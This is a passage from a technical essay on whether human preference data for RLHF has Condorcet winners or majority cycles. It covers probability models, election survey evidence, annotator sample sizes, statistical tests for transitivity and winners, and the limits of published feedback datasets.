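| 100 | 74% | 91% |

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that, with very many annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with each added response and tends to zero. With four or more responses, the chance of a cycle is higher than the chance of having no Condorcet winner, because responses that all lose to the winner can still form a cycle among themselves.

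If all rankings are equally common in a population, every pair is tied, and a sample of odd size breaks the ties by chance. With 10,001 annotators, the vote on any given pair falls within one percentage point of an even split about 95% of the time. The 8.8% figure therefore reflects cycles among very narrow majorities.

For three responses, Liu and colleagues also try drawing the shares of the six rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, instead of assuming that the rankings are equally common. In their simulation, about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle (the exact figure is one in sixteen). Majorities can be wide under this assumption, so the cycles are more substantial than those under impartial culture. But the figure still depends on treating every combination as equally plausible, which reflects ignorance about people's preferences.

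Lisa Sauermann points out in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022) that other distributions can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than impartial culture does. Suppose a population divides evenly among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Three people drawn at random from it form a cycle 22% of the time, four times as often as under impartial culture, and a large sample almost always forms one. A probability model can therefore yield almost any frequency of cycles, depending on the distribution of rankings it assumes.

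### Few annotators and many responses

Liu and colleagues' main results are for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response $y$ has a positive weight $\lambda_y$. An annotator picks a first choice, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. If all the weights are equal, the model is the same as impartial culture.

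The theorems assume that at least three annotators draw their rankings independently from the same weights. The number of annotators, $m$, stays fixed while the number of responses, $n$, grows, and all weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. Under these assumptions,

$$P(\text{cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on $m$ and the bounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to

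$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for three annotators, $n^{-2/3}$ for five and $n^{-1}$ for any even number.

Cycles become almost certain when $m$ is odd because the responses can be split into separate groups of three, each of which could form a cycle. In the Luce model, an annotator's ordering of one group is independent of their ordering of another, so the groups form cycles independently. Under impartial culture with three annotators, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic. A hundred responses contain 33 separate groups, and the probability that none is cyclic is (17/18)³³, or 15%. Bounded weights keep the chance per group above some positive minimum, so the same argument works when the weights are unequal.

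The rate for Condorcet winners is harder to derive, but for three annotators its exponent follows from the earlier formula. A response at positions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ near the top loses to a given rival with a probability of roughly $u_1u_2+u_1u_3+u_2u_3$. To beat all $n$ rivals, it needs this sum to be about $1/n$ or less, which typically means a position within $1/\sqrt n$ of the top for all three annotators. The probability of this is on the order of $n^{-3/2}$ for a given response, so with $n$ responses the chance of a winner is on the order of $n^{-1/2}$. A fuller calculation gives $2.78/\sqrt n$ for large $n$, or about 9% with 1,000 responses.

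Sauermann had already found the rate for impartial culture and an odd number of annotators. Liu and colleagues show that moderate differences in quality don't change it. They also show that the chance of a winner still tends to zero if some annotators have arbitrary preferences, even coordinated ones, as long as more than half of the panel follows the Luce model independently of them.

In simulations to check this rate, one response had a weight between 1 and 1.65, and all the others had a weight of 1. Panels of three to six annotators ranked between 100 and 400 responses, with a million runs per setting. The favoured response won about as often as the theory predicts, with a frequency proportional to $n^{-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$ for $n$ responses and $m$ annotators. This is the chance that one particular response wins, which is much smaller than the chance that a winner exists. With equal weights,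 three annotators and 100 responses, the two chances are about 0.26% and 26%. Raising the response's weight to 1.65 increases its chance to only about 1%.

### The Luce model with many annotators

The favoured response in that simulation almost never wins, yet when its weight is 1.65, 62% of the population prefers it to any given rival. To derive that percentage, we can use a lemma from the same paper. Drawing a Luce ranking is equivalent to giving each response an independent random score $U_y$ from an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda_y$, then ranking the lowest score first. An annotator therefore prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

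$$P(U_y<U_{y'})=\int_0^\infty \lambda_y e^{-\lambda_y t}\,e^{-\lambda_{y'}t}\,dt=\frac{\lambda_y}{\lambda_y+\lambda_{y'}}$$

Setting $r(y)=\log\lambda_y$ turns this into the Bradley–Terry model, so a Luce population meets the strictest of the previous section's four conditions. It has no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is its Condorcet winner, unless another response ties with it.

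For a fixed set of responses with distinct weights, adding annotators brings the panel's vote on every pair closer to the population's, so the chance of a cycle tends to zero and the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard probability bound, shows that about 250 annotators would be enough for the favoured response to beat all the others at least 95% of the time in the simulated setting with 100 responses and a weight of 1.65. Impartial culture is the exception because its weights are all equal, so adding annotators never reveals a favourite.

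The theorem therefore applies as the number of responses grows without bound and the number of annotators stays fixed. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (2025) describes this as "diametrically opposite" to the usual case of a large electorate and a fixed list of candidates. Liu and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a developer has finitely many annotators, while a language model can generate unlimited responses.

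That makes the result relevant to small panels judging many responses, but it does not show that populations have cyclic preferences. In the theorem's model, RLHF's assumption about the population is exactly true, so a reward model fitted to enough labels would recover every majority preference. When three people are a sample of millions, a cycle among them is therefore sampling noise that a reward model should ignore. The cycle is a real conflict, which no scores can represent, if the language model has to serve only those three people.

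The bounds on the weights also matter because they make each new response a serious competitor, however many there already are. Suppose instead that each response has half the weight of the one before it. The first response then has more than half of the total weight, so each annotator ranks it first with a probability above one half. In a panel of three, the probability that at least two annotators rank it first, which makes it the Condorcet winner, is also above one half, no matter how many other responses there are. Cycles still become almost certain as the list grows, because each group of three neighbouring responses has the same chance of forming one, but cycles among the other responses don't prevent the first from being the Condorcet winner. Answers to a factual question with only one correct answer may be closer to this case than to bounded weights.

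### Single-peaked preferences and value restriction

None of these models assumes that annotators share a way of seeing the responses. People often do, and some kinds of shared structure rule out cycles completely. The best known is single-peakedness, which Duncan Black studied in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the responses can be placed along a line so that every annotator has an ideal point and likes responses less the further they lie from it in either direction.

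Suppose a short, a medium and a long response differ only in length. Of 100 annotators, 40 like the short one best, 25 the medium one and 35 the long one. If their preferences are single-peaked, those who like the long one best prefer medium to short, and those who like the short one best prefer medium to long. The medium response therefore beats the short one by 60 to 40 and the long one by 65 to 35, which makes it the Condorcet winner even though it has the fewest first choices.

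The argument works for any number of responses. If an odd number of annotators are ordered by their favourite length, the middle annotator's favourite wins a majority against any shorter or longer response. Against a shorter response, it gets the votes of the middle annotator and everyone whose favourite is at least as long. Against a longer one, it gets the votes of the middle annotator and everyone whose favourite is no longer than theirs.

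Amartya Sen's value restriction, from 1966, is more general than single-peakedness. It requires every set of three responses to include one that no annotator ranks first among the three, one that none ranks last, or one that none ranks in the middle. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because the response that lies between the other two on the scale is never ranked last. The condition also holds for a full answer, an answer with a warning and a refusal if every annotator considers the refusal either the best option or the worst. Nobody then ranks the refusal in the middle, so the condition holds even if annotators disagree about everything else.

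To see why this excludes cycles, suppose a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so at least one person prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks A > B > C. By the same reasoning, someone ranks B > C > A and someone ranks C > A > B. Each response appears in every position across these three rankings, so the profile violates value restriction.

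Neither condition guarantees that RLHF finds the winner. In the colour example, the five people have single-peaked preferences on the line blue–red–green, since none of them ranks red last, yet the fit misses the winner.

A few exceptions can also break the guarantee. Suppose 49.5% of annotators rank the responses short > medium > long, 49.5% rank them medium > long > short, and the remaining 1% rank them long > short > medium. Only the last group violates single-peakedness, but a majority prefers short to medium, another prefers medium to long, and another prefers long to short. Two of these majorities are just 50.5%. More generally, if a share $x$ of annotators ranks the medium response last, the weakest majority in any cycle of the three responses is at most $(1+x)/2$. Nearly single-peaked preferences can therefore contain a cycle only if at least one of its majorities is nearly tied.

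### Evidence from elections

Election surveys show which of these models is closer to how people rank things they care about. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), the largest study of cycles, uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, in which research teams ask voters in many countries the same questions after national elections. The data covers 424,413 respondents in 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) across 59 countries.

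Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated parties at the bottom. They then counted the votes for each pair. No parliamentary election had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner, and only one presidential election did, in Peru in 2011.

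A survey is only a sample of the electorate, so the authors also tested how easily chance could change the outcome. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from its respondents and looked for a winner in each. In 232 of the 253 elections, none of the samples had a cycle. Adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, to break ties and imitate careless answers, made little difference. The Peruvian cycle was not robust, since 73.9% of that election's new samples had no cycle. It disappeared when the authors weighted respondents to correct for groups the survey had under-represented, and Alejandro Toledo then won every contest in 96.7% of the samples.

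The statistical test is stricter on cycles than on winners. Under the rule in Barbaro and Kurella's working paper of January 2025, a cycle in the survey counts only if at least 95% of the new samples also have one. A cycle among three parties in a close race could hardly meet that standard. If the survey shows no cycle, they reject that result when more than 5% of the new samples have one. By that rule, the published figures leave two parliamentary elections in doubt, Peru in 2011 (cycles in about 18% of samples) and Iceland in 2003 (about 11%). Barbaro and Kurella attribute Peru's result to the missing weights and Iceland's to tied ratings. Even without these explanations, cycles would be possible in only a handful of elections.

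The count of triples is more informative because it includes cycles among the parties or candidates below the winner. The 253 elections contain 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, and only five (0.06%) form a cycle. The impartial culture model predicts about 710.

Other researchers have found a few probable cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports a real one from a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that cyclic preferences occur in practice. *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2016) suggests that Republican voters may have had cyclic preferences among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker in 2015, when the party had a record number of candidates. Barbaro and Kurella count only two earlier national elections with a likely cycle, Denmark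 in 1994 and the United States in 2016. They also mention a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others. This was because of ties rather than cycles, since every election had a party that beat or tied each of the others.

The left–right scale seems to partly explain why cycles are so rare. Barbaro and Kurella find that people give lower ratings to parties further from them on this scale, and that voters seldom rank a party last among three if it lies between the other two. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties. But one dimension was often not enough to explain the ratings, which required two underlying factors in 34% of elections and three in 49%. These electorates still had Condorcet winners, although in theory preferences over several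 dimensions guarantee one only under very special symmetry.

The Dutch case also shows that narrow majorities don't make a cycle likely. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results were reversed and D66 still beat GroenLinks, there would be a cycle. But a sample with more VVD supporters would help the VVD against both parties, so one reversal makes the other less likely. Only people who rank GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66 favour both reversals, and they made up about 5% of the sample.

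The same data provides a rough test of the Borda ranking, which a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces when annotators compare all pairs equally often. The Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4% of cases, but in 85% of those where the Condorcet winner was a conservative or Christian democratic party. This suggests that the two usually agree for real preferences over a short list, and that the disagreement in the colour example is an exception.

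### Small samples of voters

Most feedback datasets have few annotators per prompt, so it matters how well a small sample reflects the majority preferences of a population. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, studied this using voters' preferences over three parties or candidates from eight national surveys in Germany, France and the United States. They drew samples of 2 to 10,000 respondents, repeated each draw 10,000 times, and compared the majorities in the samples with those in the full survey.

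In the 1996 American survey, Bill Clinton beat both Bob Dole and Ross Perot. Samples of 20 people had a cycle less than 1% of the time, but they failed to pick Clinton as the winner about 14% of the time. In the 1976 German survey, the two largest parties were only two percentage points apart. Samples of three people had a cycle 2% of the time and the wrong winner 52% of the time, and even samples of 2,000 people picked the right winner only 81% of the time. Among respondents to the 1988 French survey who called themselves communists, samples of three people picked the group's winner more than 99% of the time.

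In all eight surveys, a sample was more likely to have the wrong majority order than to have a cycle, at every sample size. Regenwetter and colleagues also found that cycles became rarer as samples grew, whereas under impartial culture they become more common. They conclude that researchers should worry more about samples that misrepresent the population than about cycles. Small panels of annotators carry the same risk, and the next section discusses how many people are needed to avoid it.

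### From parties to model responses

The election results typically come from well over a thousand people judging at most nine options. RLHF often has a handful of annotators or fewer, and no natural limit on the number of responses. We can adjust for the length of the list by using the rate of cycles per triple. If triples of responses were cyclic at the same rate as triples of parties, nine responses, which form 84 triples, would contain 0.05 cyclic triples on average, so at most about one prompt in twenty would have any cycle. A hundred responses form 161,700 triples, about 100 of which would be cyclic. Cycles would therefore be nearly unavoidable on long lists, although many could be among responses that a Condorcet winner beats.

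The rate may not hold for alignment datasets. Voters have known the parties for years and recognise the issues on which the parties compete. Two responses sampled from the same language model may differ by only a few words, and annotators may judge them by different criteria, such as length, tone or accuracy. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the few cycles in earlier election studies tended to involve low-ranked options that voters could not easily tell apart. Near-identical responses are more like those options than like leading parties, and when votes are close to even on every pair, impartial culture describes them better. However, a cycle among paraphrases would do little harm to users, since it would hardly matter which one the model chose.

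Prompts also differ more than national elections do. A question with a plainly correct answer may produce the kind of agreement found among the French communists, where almost any panel identifies the winner. A request for an opinion on a divisive topic may resemble Germany in 1976. An average over a whole dataset would mix the two kinds of prompt, and could make cycles look negligible even if they were common on the prompts where people disagree most.

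Collecting preferences as ratings could also hide cycles. Barbaro and Kurella built each ranking from one person's ratings, which can never show that person preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. RLHF annotators usually compare responses directly, and someone who attends to length in one comparison and accuracy in the next can easily give such answers. Election studies based on ratings exclude this source of cycles, so their results apply most directly to feedback in which each annotator rates or ranks all the responses together.

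## How a Condorcet winner could be measured

A study to measure how often prompts have a Condorcet winner would look more like an election survey than an ordinary feedback dataset. Researchers would define a population, such as the adults of one country or the users of one product, and draw annotators from it at random. They would draw prompts at random from the kinds of requests the model has to handle, and generate at least three responses to each. Many annotators would then judge every pair of responses to the same prompt.

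Ordinary datasets rarely meet that last requirement. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that in reward modelling a response typically appears in only one comparison. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The 130 models there had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. That is plenty for majority votes between models, but a majority for one model across all prompts does not show which response wins on a particular prompt, or whether any does.

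### Ties, repeats and annotator identities

Annotators need a way to express indifference. In the 1996 American survey that Regenwetter and colleagues used, 50% of respondents preferred Dole to Perot, 36% preferred Perot to Dole, and 14% were indifferent. Dole beats Perot if a majority only has to outnumber the other side, but not if it has to be more than half of all respondents. Halpern and colleagues mention the convention of counting a tie as half a vote for each option, which gives Dole 57% and always favours the side with more supporters. Any model fitted to the data must also handle ties, and *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) lists several recent extensions of the standard ranking models that do.

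Annotators who have to choose but have no preference may pick whichever response comes first, so the order should vary. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had language models choose between items and showed every pair in both orders, with four wordings of the question and random labels for the items. A study of people could show each pair in one order to some annotators and in the other order to the rest.

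Some annotators should also judge the same pair twice, with other tasks in between so that they don't rely on memory. Suppose each person has a settled preference but picks the wrong response with probability $e$. Their two answers then agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so an agreement rate of 68% implies that $e$ is 20%. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) describes experiments with gambles in which estimated error rates ran from a few percent to more than 20%. At 20%, a true majority of 60% appears as 56%. Such errors shrink every majority but don't reverse any, so the study needs more judgments, but the errors don't create cycles in a large sample.

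Finally, the dataset should record who made each judgment. Without this, we can't tell whether a cycle comes from people who disagree with one another or from people who contradict themselves. Researchers also need identities to measure uncertainty, because one person's answers on different pairs are related. When they resample the data, they should draw whole annotators with all their answers. In the colour example, blue won both of its contests much more often when the same five people voted on every pair than when each pair had new people.

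### Rankings, ratings and pairwise choices

Annotators could rank all the responses at once, rate each one, or choose between two at a time. Rankings, like the ratings in the election surveys, force each annotator's recorded preferences to be transitive, so they can reveal a cycle among majorities but not one within a single person's judgments.

Researchers who collect ratings may also be tempted to publish only the averages, which can never form a cycle. If the five people in the colour example gave 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, the totals would be the Borda counts, which put red on top even though a majority prefers blue to red. We need each person's own ratings to detect that majority.

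Pairwise choices let annotators contradict themselves, but they take more work. Four responses require six choices, and nine require 36. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that earlier studies of search results found trained judges' preferences to be transitive, which let researchers infer many judgments instead of collecting them. The paper examines whether this is also true of crowd workers. Researchers studying cycles can't infer judgments this way, because inferring that someone prefers A to C from their other choices assumes that their preferences contain no cycle.

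Three responses are also too few to test individual consistency well. Someone who chooses at random on each of the three pairs produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, since six of the eight possible patterns match a ranking. With four responses, only 24 of the 64 possible patterns match a ranking, so random choices produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. *Testing transitivity of preferences* recommends larger sets for this reason. A good compromise would be to collect every pairwise choice and later have some of the same annotators rank the responses, which would show how much the result depends on the format.

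### Sparse labels create false cycles

In the population where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the chance of a false cycle is 24% if a different annotator labels each pair once. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%, and its reverse has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6%.

If all three majorities have size $p$, the same sum is

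$$p^2(1-p)+(1-p)^2p=p(1-p)$$

so even majorities of 90% give a false cycle 9% of the time. Larger panels help slowly. With a separate panel for each pair, $p$ becomes the probability that the panel's vote matches the population's majority:

| Annotators per pair | Chance that one vote is right | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | 68% | 22% |
| 25 | 85% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

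We can therefore learn almost nothing about the population by counting cycles in single labels. If the population's majorities formed a cycle, each with two-thirds support, three single labels would show a cycle with probability $(2/3)^3+(1/3)^3$, or 33%. A thousand such prompts would yield about 330 recorded cycles, while a thousand prompts with no cycle and 60% majorities would yield about 240. The count also depends on the size of the majorities, which we can't determine from single labels. And if one consistent annotator labelled all three pairs of each prompt, neither dataset would contain any cycles.

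### How many annotators

Hoeffding's inequality shows how large a panel has to be. If a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the population prefers one response and $k$ randomly drawn annotators vote, the vote goes the wrong way or ties with probability at most $e^{-2k\delta^2}$. Four responses form six pairs. The chance that at least one of the six votes is wrong is no greater than the sum of the six separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most 5% if

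$$6e^{-2k\delta^2}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k\ge\frac{\ln 120}{2\delta^2}$$

| Smallest majority | Annotators per pair | Judgments per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 23,938 | 143,628 |
| 55% | 958 | 5,748 |
| 60% | 240 | 1,440 |
| 65% | 107 | 642 |

The union bound holds even if votes on different pairs are correlated, so the same people can judge all six pairs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate. A normal approximation gives about 570 annotators per pair for majorities of 55% and about 60 for majorities of 65%. The number of responses matters much less than the margin. Going from four responses to nine increases the pairs from six to 36, but raises the Hoeffding estimate for 55% majorities only from 958 to 1,316 annotators per pair.

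The winner can be easier to identify in real preferences than in the worst case. In the 1996 American survey, where the closest contest was 57% to 43% with ties split, samples of five people gave the right winner 63% of the time and the whole majority order 29% of the time. With 101 people, the figures were more than 99% and 92%. But in the 1976 German survey, where the leading parties were nearly level, even samples of 500 gave the right winner only 66% of the time.

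The table assumes that no majority is narrower than the stated size, which the researchers can't know beforehand. To confirm a majority from the data alone, they need an interval around the observed share that excludes one half. With 100 annotators, Hoeffding intervals that hold for all six pairs at once with 95% probability extend about 17 percentage points in each direction, so a vote of 65 to 35 would leave that pair undecided. Confirming six true majorities of 65% with 95% probability takes about 460 annotators instead of 107.

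The study also needs many prompts. If researchers examine 300 and find no cycles, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such prompts have one, provided they would have detected any that existed. At 642 judgments per prompt, 300 prompts require 192,600 judgments, about three times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues released for summaries. At 5,748 per prompt, they require 1.7 million.

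### Tests for cycles

Researchers can choose from several formal tests, which don't all have the same null hypothesis (the claim presumed true until the data contradict it).

| Property tested | Null hypothesis | What may still be true if the test does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Majorities form no cycle | There is a cycle with a narrow majority |
| Triangle inequalities | Every choice follows some ranking | Majorities form a cycle |
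| Condorcet winner | Some response beats all the others | The winner's lead is too narrow to confirm |
| Bradley–Terry fit | One set of scores explains every share | The comparisons that would show a misfit are missing |
| Single noisy order | Strong stochastic transitivity holds | Violations are too small for the sample |

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if at least half of the annotators prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C, then at least half prefer A to C. If there are no exact ties, this is the same as having no Condorcet cycle.

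An observed cycle is only as well supported as its weakest majority. Suppose 100 annotators judge each pair, and A beats B with 62 votes, B beats C with 60, and C beats A with 58. If the population were evenly split between C and A, C would still get 58 or more votes in 6.7% of samples. The cycle is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, however large the other two majorities are. This doesn't show that the population has no cycle, because we would expect votes like these if it had one.

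*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) develops a test that limits both the chance of reporting a false cycle and the chance of missing a real one, so a finding of "no cycle" is evidence that none exists. The test assumes that every majority exceeds one half by more than some minimum $h$. In the worst case, the number of judgments needed grows with $1/h^2$ and with the square of the number of responses.

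The same paper proves that any test that does this for strong stochastic transitivity needs an infinite expected number of comparisons in some cases. For example, the profile with three 60% majorities only just meets the condition, because A does as well against C as B does, and it would fail if A's share against C were 59.99%. The smaller the gap, the more annotators a study needs to tell the two cases apart. A study can therefore refute the condition that lets a Bradley–Terry fit recover the majority order, but it can't confirm it to the same standard.

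The triangle inequalities concern individuals. If every choice follows some ranking, even one that varies from moment to moment, then for any three responses

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1$$

According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, these inequalities fully describe such choices for up to five options, and they neither imply weak stochastic transitivity nor follow from it. The cycle with two-thirds majorities satisfies them, with a left-hand side of exactly 1. Shares of 90%, 90% and 60% violate them although they form no cycle. If the same annotators judged every pair and 70% majorities formed a cycle, the left-hand side would be 1.1, and at least 10% of the annotators must have made cyclic choices themselves.

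Psychologists usually apply these inequalities to one person who makes the same choices many times. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used five items and 15 choices on each of the ten pairs. Unstable answers can satisfy the inequalities, because a person may switch between rankings without holding a circular preference.

Some studies instead take random choice as the null hypothesis and accept transitivity unless cycles occur more often than they would by chance. *Testing transitivity of preferences* rejects this approach. Random choices among four responses usually contain a cycle, so a group would count as transitive even if half of its annotators made cyclic choices.

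### Tests for a Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner can exist alongside cycles, so testing for a winner is separate from testing for cycles, and it requires confirming fewer majorities. Four responses form six pairs. We can show that one response wins by confirming its majorities over the other three, or that none wins by confirming four majorities, one defeat for each response.

Most methods for identifying a Condorcet winner come from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one a person prefers, and uses the answer to pick the next pair. Many of these algorithms assume a Condorcet winner and will name one even if there is none. In *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits*, Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm that can also stop and report that no winner exists. It limits the chance of wrongly naming a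 winner and of wrongly reporting that there is none, assuming a minimum margin of preference between options. They also object that earlier claims that some applications lack a Condorcet winner were based on looking at the data afterwards, with no statistical test.

Most of the comparisons needed to identify a Condorcet winner go to confirming narrow majorities. Confirming that A beats B takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between A's share and one half. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that an algorithm can often avoid the closest contests. If 51% of people prefer A to B but 70% prefer C to B, showing that B loses to C takes about 1/400 as many comparisons as showing that B loses to A. Once B, C and D have each lost to another option, A is the only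 possible Condorcet winner left.

That reasoning works only because Saad and colleagues assume that a winner exists. If A and B are nearly level, B might beat A, in which case each of the four responses would have lost at least one comparison and there would be no winner. A study of how often winners exist has to settle the close contest directly or report it as undecided.

### Tests of fit

To see whether a single set of scores can describe the preferences, researchers can fit one and examine what is left over. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, start with the statistic

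$$R=\sum_{(i,j)}n_{ij}\big(\bar y_{ij}-(\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j)\big)^2$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between options $i$ and $j$, $\bar y_{ij}$ is the average result, and $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat\mu_j$ are the fitted scores. They develop the test for results that record how far one option is ahead, and discuss how it extends to simple choices and the Bradley–Terry model. If $R$ is larger than random variation would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that differences between scores account for all the results.

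The test has no power if the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they link the responses without closing a loop. Scores can then match every result exactly, and $R$ is zero. The earlier example, in which the fit put B above A although a 60% majority preferred A, used such a tree. If each response has its own score, a dataset with one pair per prompt consists entirely of such trees, so a perfect fit to it is no evidence for the Bradley–Terry model.

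A poor Bradley–Terry fit doesn't imply a Condorcet cycle either. Singh and Davidov call any departure from score differences cyclical, and the profile with three 60% majorities departs from them even though A beats both rivals. The best Bradley–Terry fit to that profile predicts 57%, 57% and 63%. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 600 annotators in each of three separate panels to detect errors this small 80% of the time. With 50 annotators per pair, the test would usually fail to reject the model, even though it is false.

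Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity by comparing the real data with simulated data, without relying on the logistic curve. They order the items by Borda score and take every set of three, with A above B and B above C. The condition requires A's share against C to be at least as large as both A's share against B and B's share against C. They record any shortfall as a positive number and everything else as zero, then average. Sampling error alone makes this average positive, because errors in the other direction are recorded as zero and can't cancel the shortfalls. They therefore estimate a curve that turns gaps in Borda score into win probabilities, generate many artificial datasets from it, and check whether the real average exceeds the simulated ones.

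A significant excess is evidence against a single ordering with independent noise. It doesn't show that majority preferences form a cycle, since the colour example violates strong stochastic transitivity without one. Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to a mixture of several consistent orderings.

### Which responses to compare

These results apply only to the responses that the researchers sampled. Suppose A is the winner among four responses and we add a fifth, E. If A beats E, A remains the winner. If E beats A and all the others, E becomes the winner. If E beats A but loses to any other response, the prompt no longer has a winner. Adding a response can also create a winner, as D did when it beat all three members of a cycle.

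Even without cycles, winning among four responses is weak evidence that a response would beat everything else the language model might produce. If majorities rank all possible responses in one order and the researchers sample from them independently, each of five responses is equally likely to be the best, so a fifth response beats the winner of the first four one time in five. With 100 more responses instead of one, the original winner remains unbeaten only 4 times in 104.

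Halpern and colleagues note that feedback has to generalise to unseen responses, unseen prompts and people outside the sample. Randomly sampling prompts and annotators helps with the last two. For unseen responses, researchers can at least measure how the share of sets with a Condorcet winner changes as the sets grow. If annotators judge all 28 pairs among eight responses, the data contain 56 sets of three and 70 sets of four. If the share drops steadily with set size, that would be a reason not to apply a result for four responses to a model that can write millions.

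Near-duplicates can also make the winner hard to identify. If two paraphrases both beat everything else, the winner depends on a vote between them that is close to even. If that vote splits 51% to 49%, settling it along with the other five pairs takes almost 24,000 annotators. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) notes that identical copies can change both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner. A copy can also remove a strict Condorcet winner, because a response ties with its own copy and so doesn't beat every alternative.

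Paraphrases also produce meaningless cycles. If people have no real preference among three paraphrases and a separate panel votes on each pair, the results form a cycle 25% of the time, regardless of panel size. If a single panel votes on all three pairs, the chance is only 6% to 9%, as under impartial culture.

Researchers can merge responses that give the same answer before looking for a Condorcet winner. Exact copies are easy to merge, but other responses require a rule for how similar two texts must be to count as one answer, and a loose rule could hide differences that people care about. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the votes and publish the results both with and without merging. They should also describe how they generated the responses, because several samples from one model will usually contain more paraphrases than one sample from each of several models.

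### What to report

A single number can't describe the preference structure of a dataset. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes an "intransitivity ratio" as a measure of how far to trust a ranking built from pairwise choices. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on a neuroscience study, object to a descriptive index of intransitivity because it doesn't rest on any model of how people choose. They reclassified the study's participants with two formal models of transitive preference instead. For RLHF, a ratio would be useful alongside figures that separate winners from cycles and real cycles from noise:

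- the share of prompts with a confirmed winner, with confirmation that there is none, and undecided
- the share of prompts with a confirmed cycle, with confirmation that there is none, and undecided
- the share of cycles that include the top responses, as opposed to responses that a winner beats
- the distribution of majority sizes, above all the winner's narrowest majority
- how often the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score
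- how often annotators contradict themselves, and how often they declare a tie
- the numbers of annotators, prompts and responses, and how the researchers sampled each

These figures should come separately for factual questions and for requests for opinions.

The total should include undecided prompts. These have narrow majorities, where cycles are most likely, so dropping them would make winners look more common than they are. Suppose a study of 300 prompts confirmed a winner on 200, ruled one out on 3, and left 97 undecided. The share with a winner could be anywhere from 67% to 99%, but counting only the decided prompts would give 98.5%.

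## What published feedback datasets show

None of the main human feedback datasets allows a proper count of Condorcet winners, because none contains separate judgments from several people on every pair of responses in a set of three or more.

### The main datasets

Three of the datasets in the table come from early RLHF projects: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and OpenAI's unpublished rankings for InstructGPT. Volunteers built OpenAssistant, Nvidia built HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the Allen Institute for AI built MultiPref. For PRISM, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored their answers. For Meta's Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four responses. "Coded" means that the release replaces names with codes, so researchers can still tell which answers came from the same person.

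| Dataset | Responses judged together | Annotators per comparison | Format | Annotator identities | Could a Condorcet winner be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 | Choice | No | No |
| OpenAI summaries | 2 | Usually 1 | Choice | Coded | Only if several pairs cover the same post |
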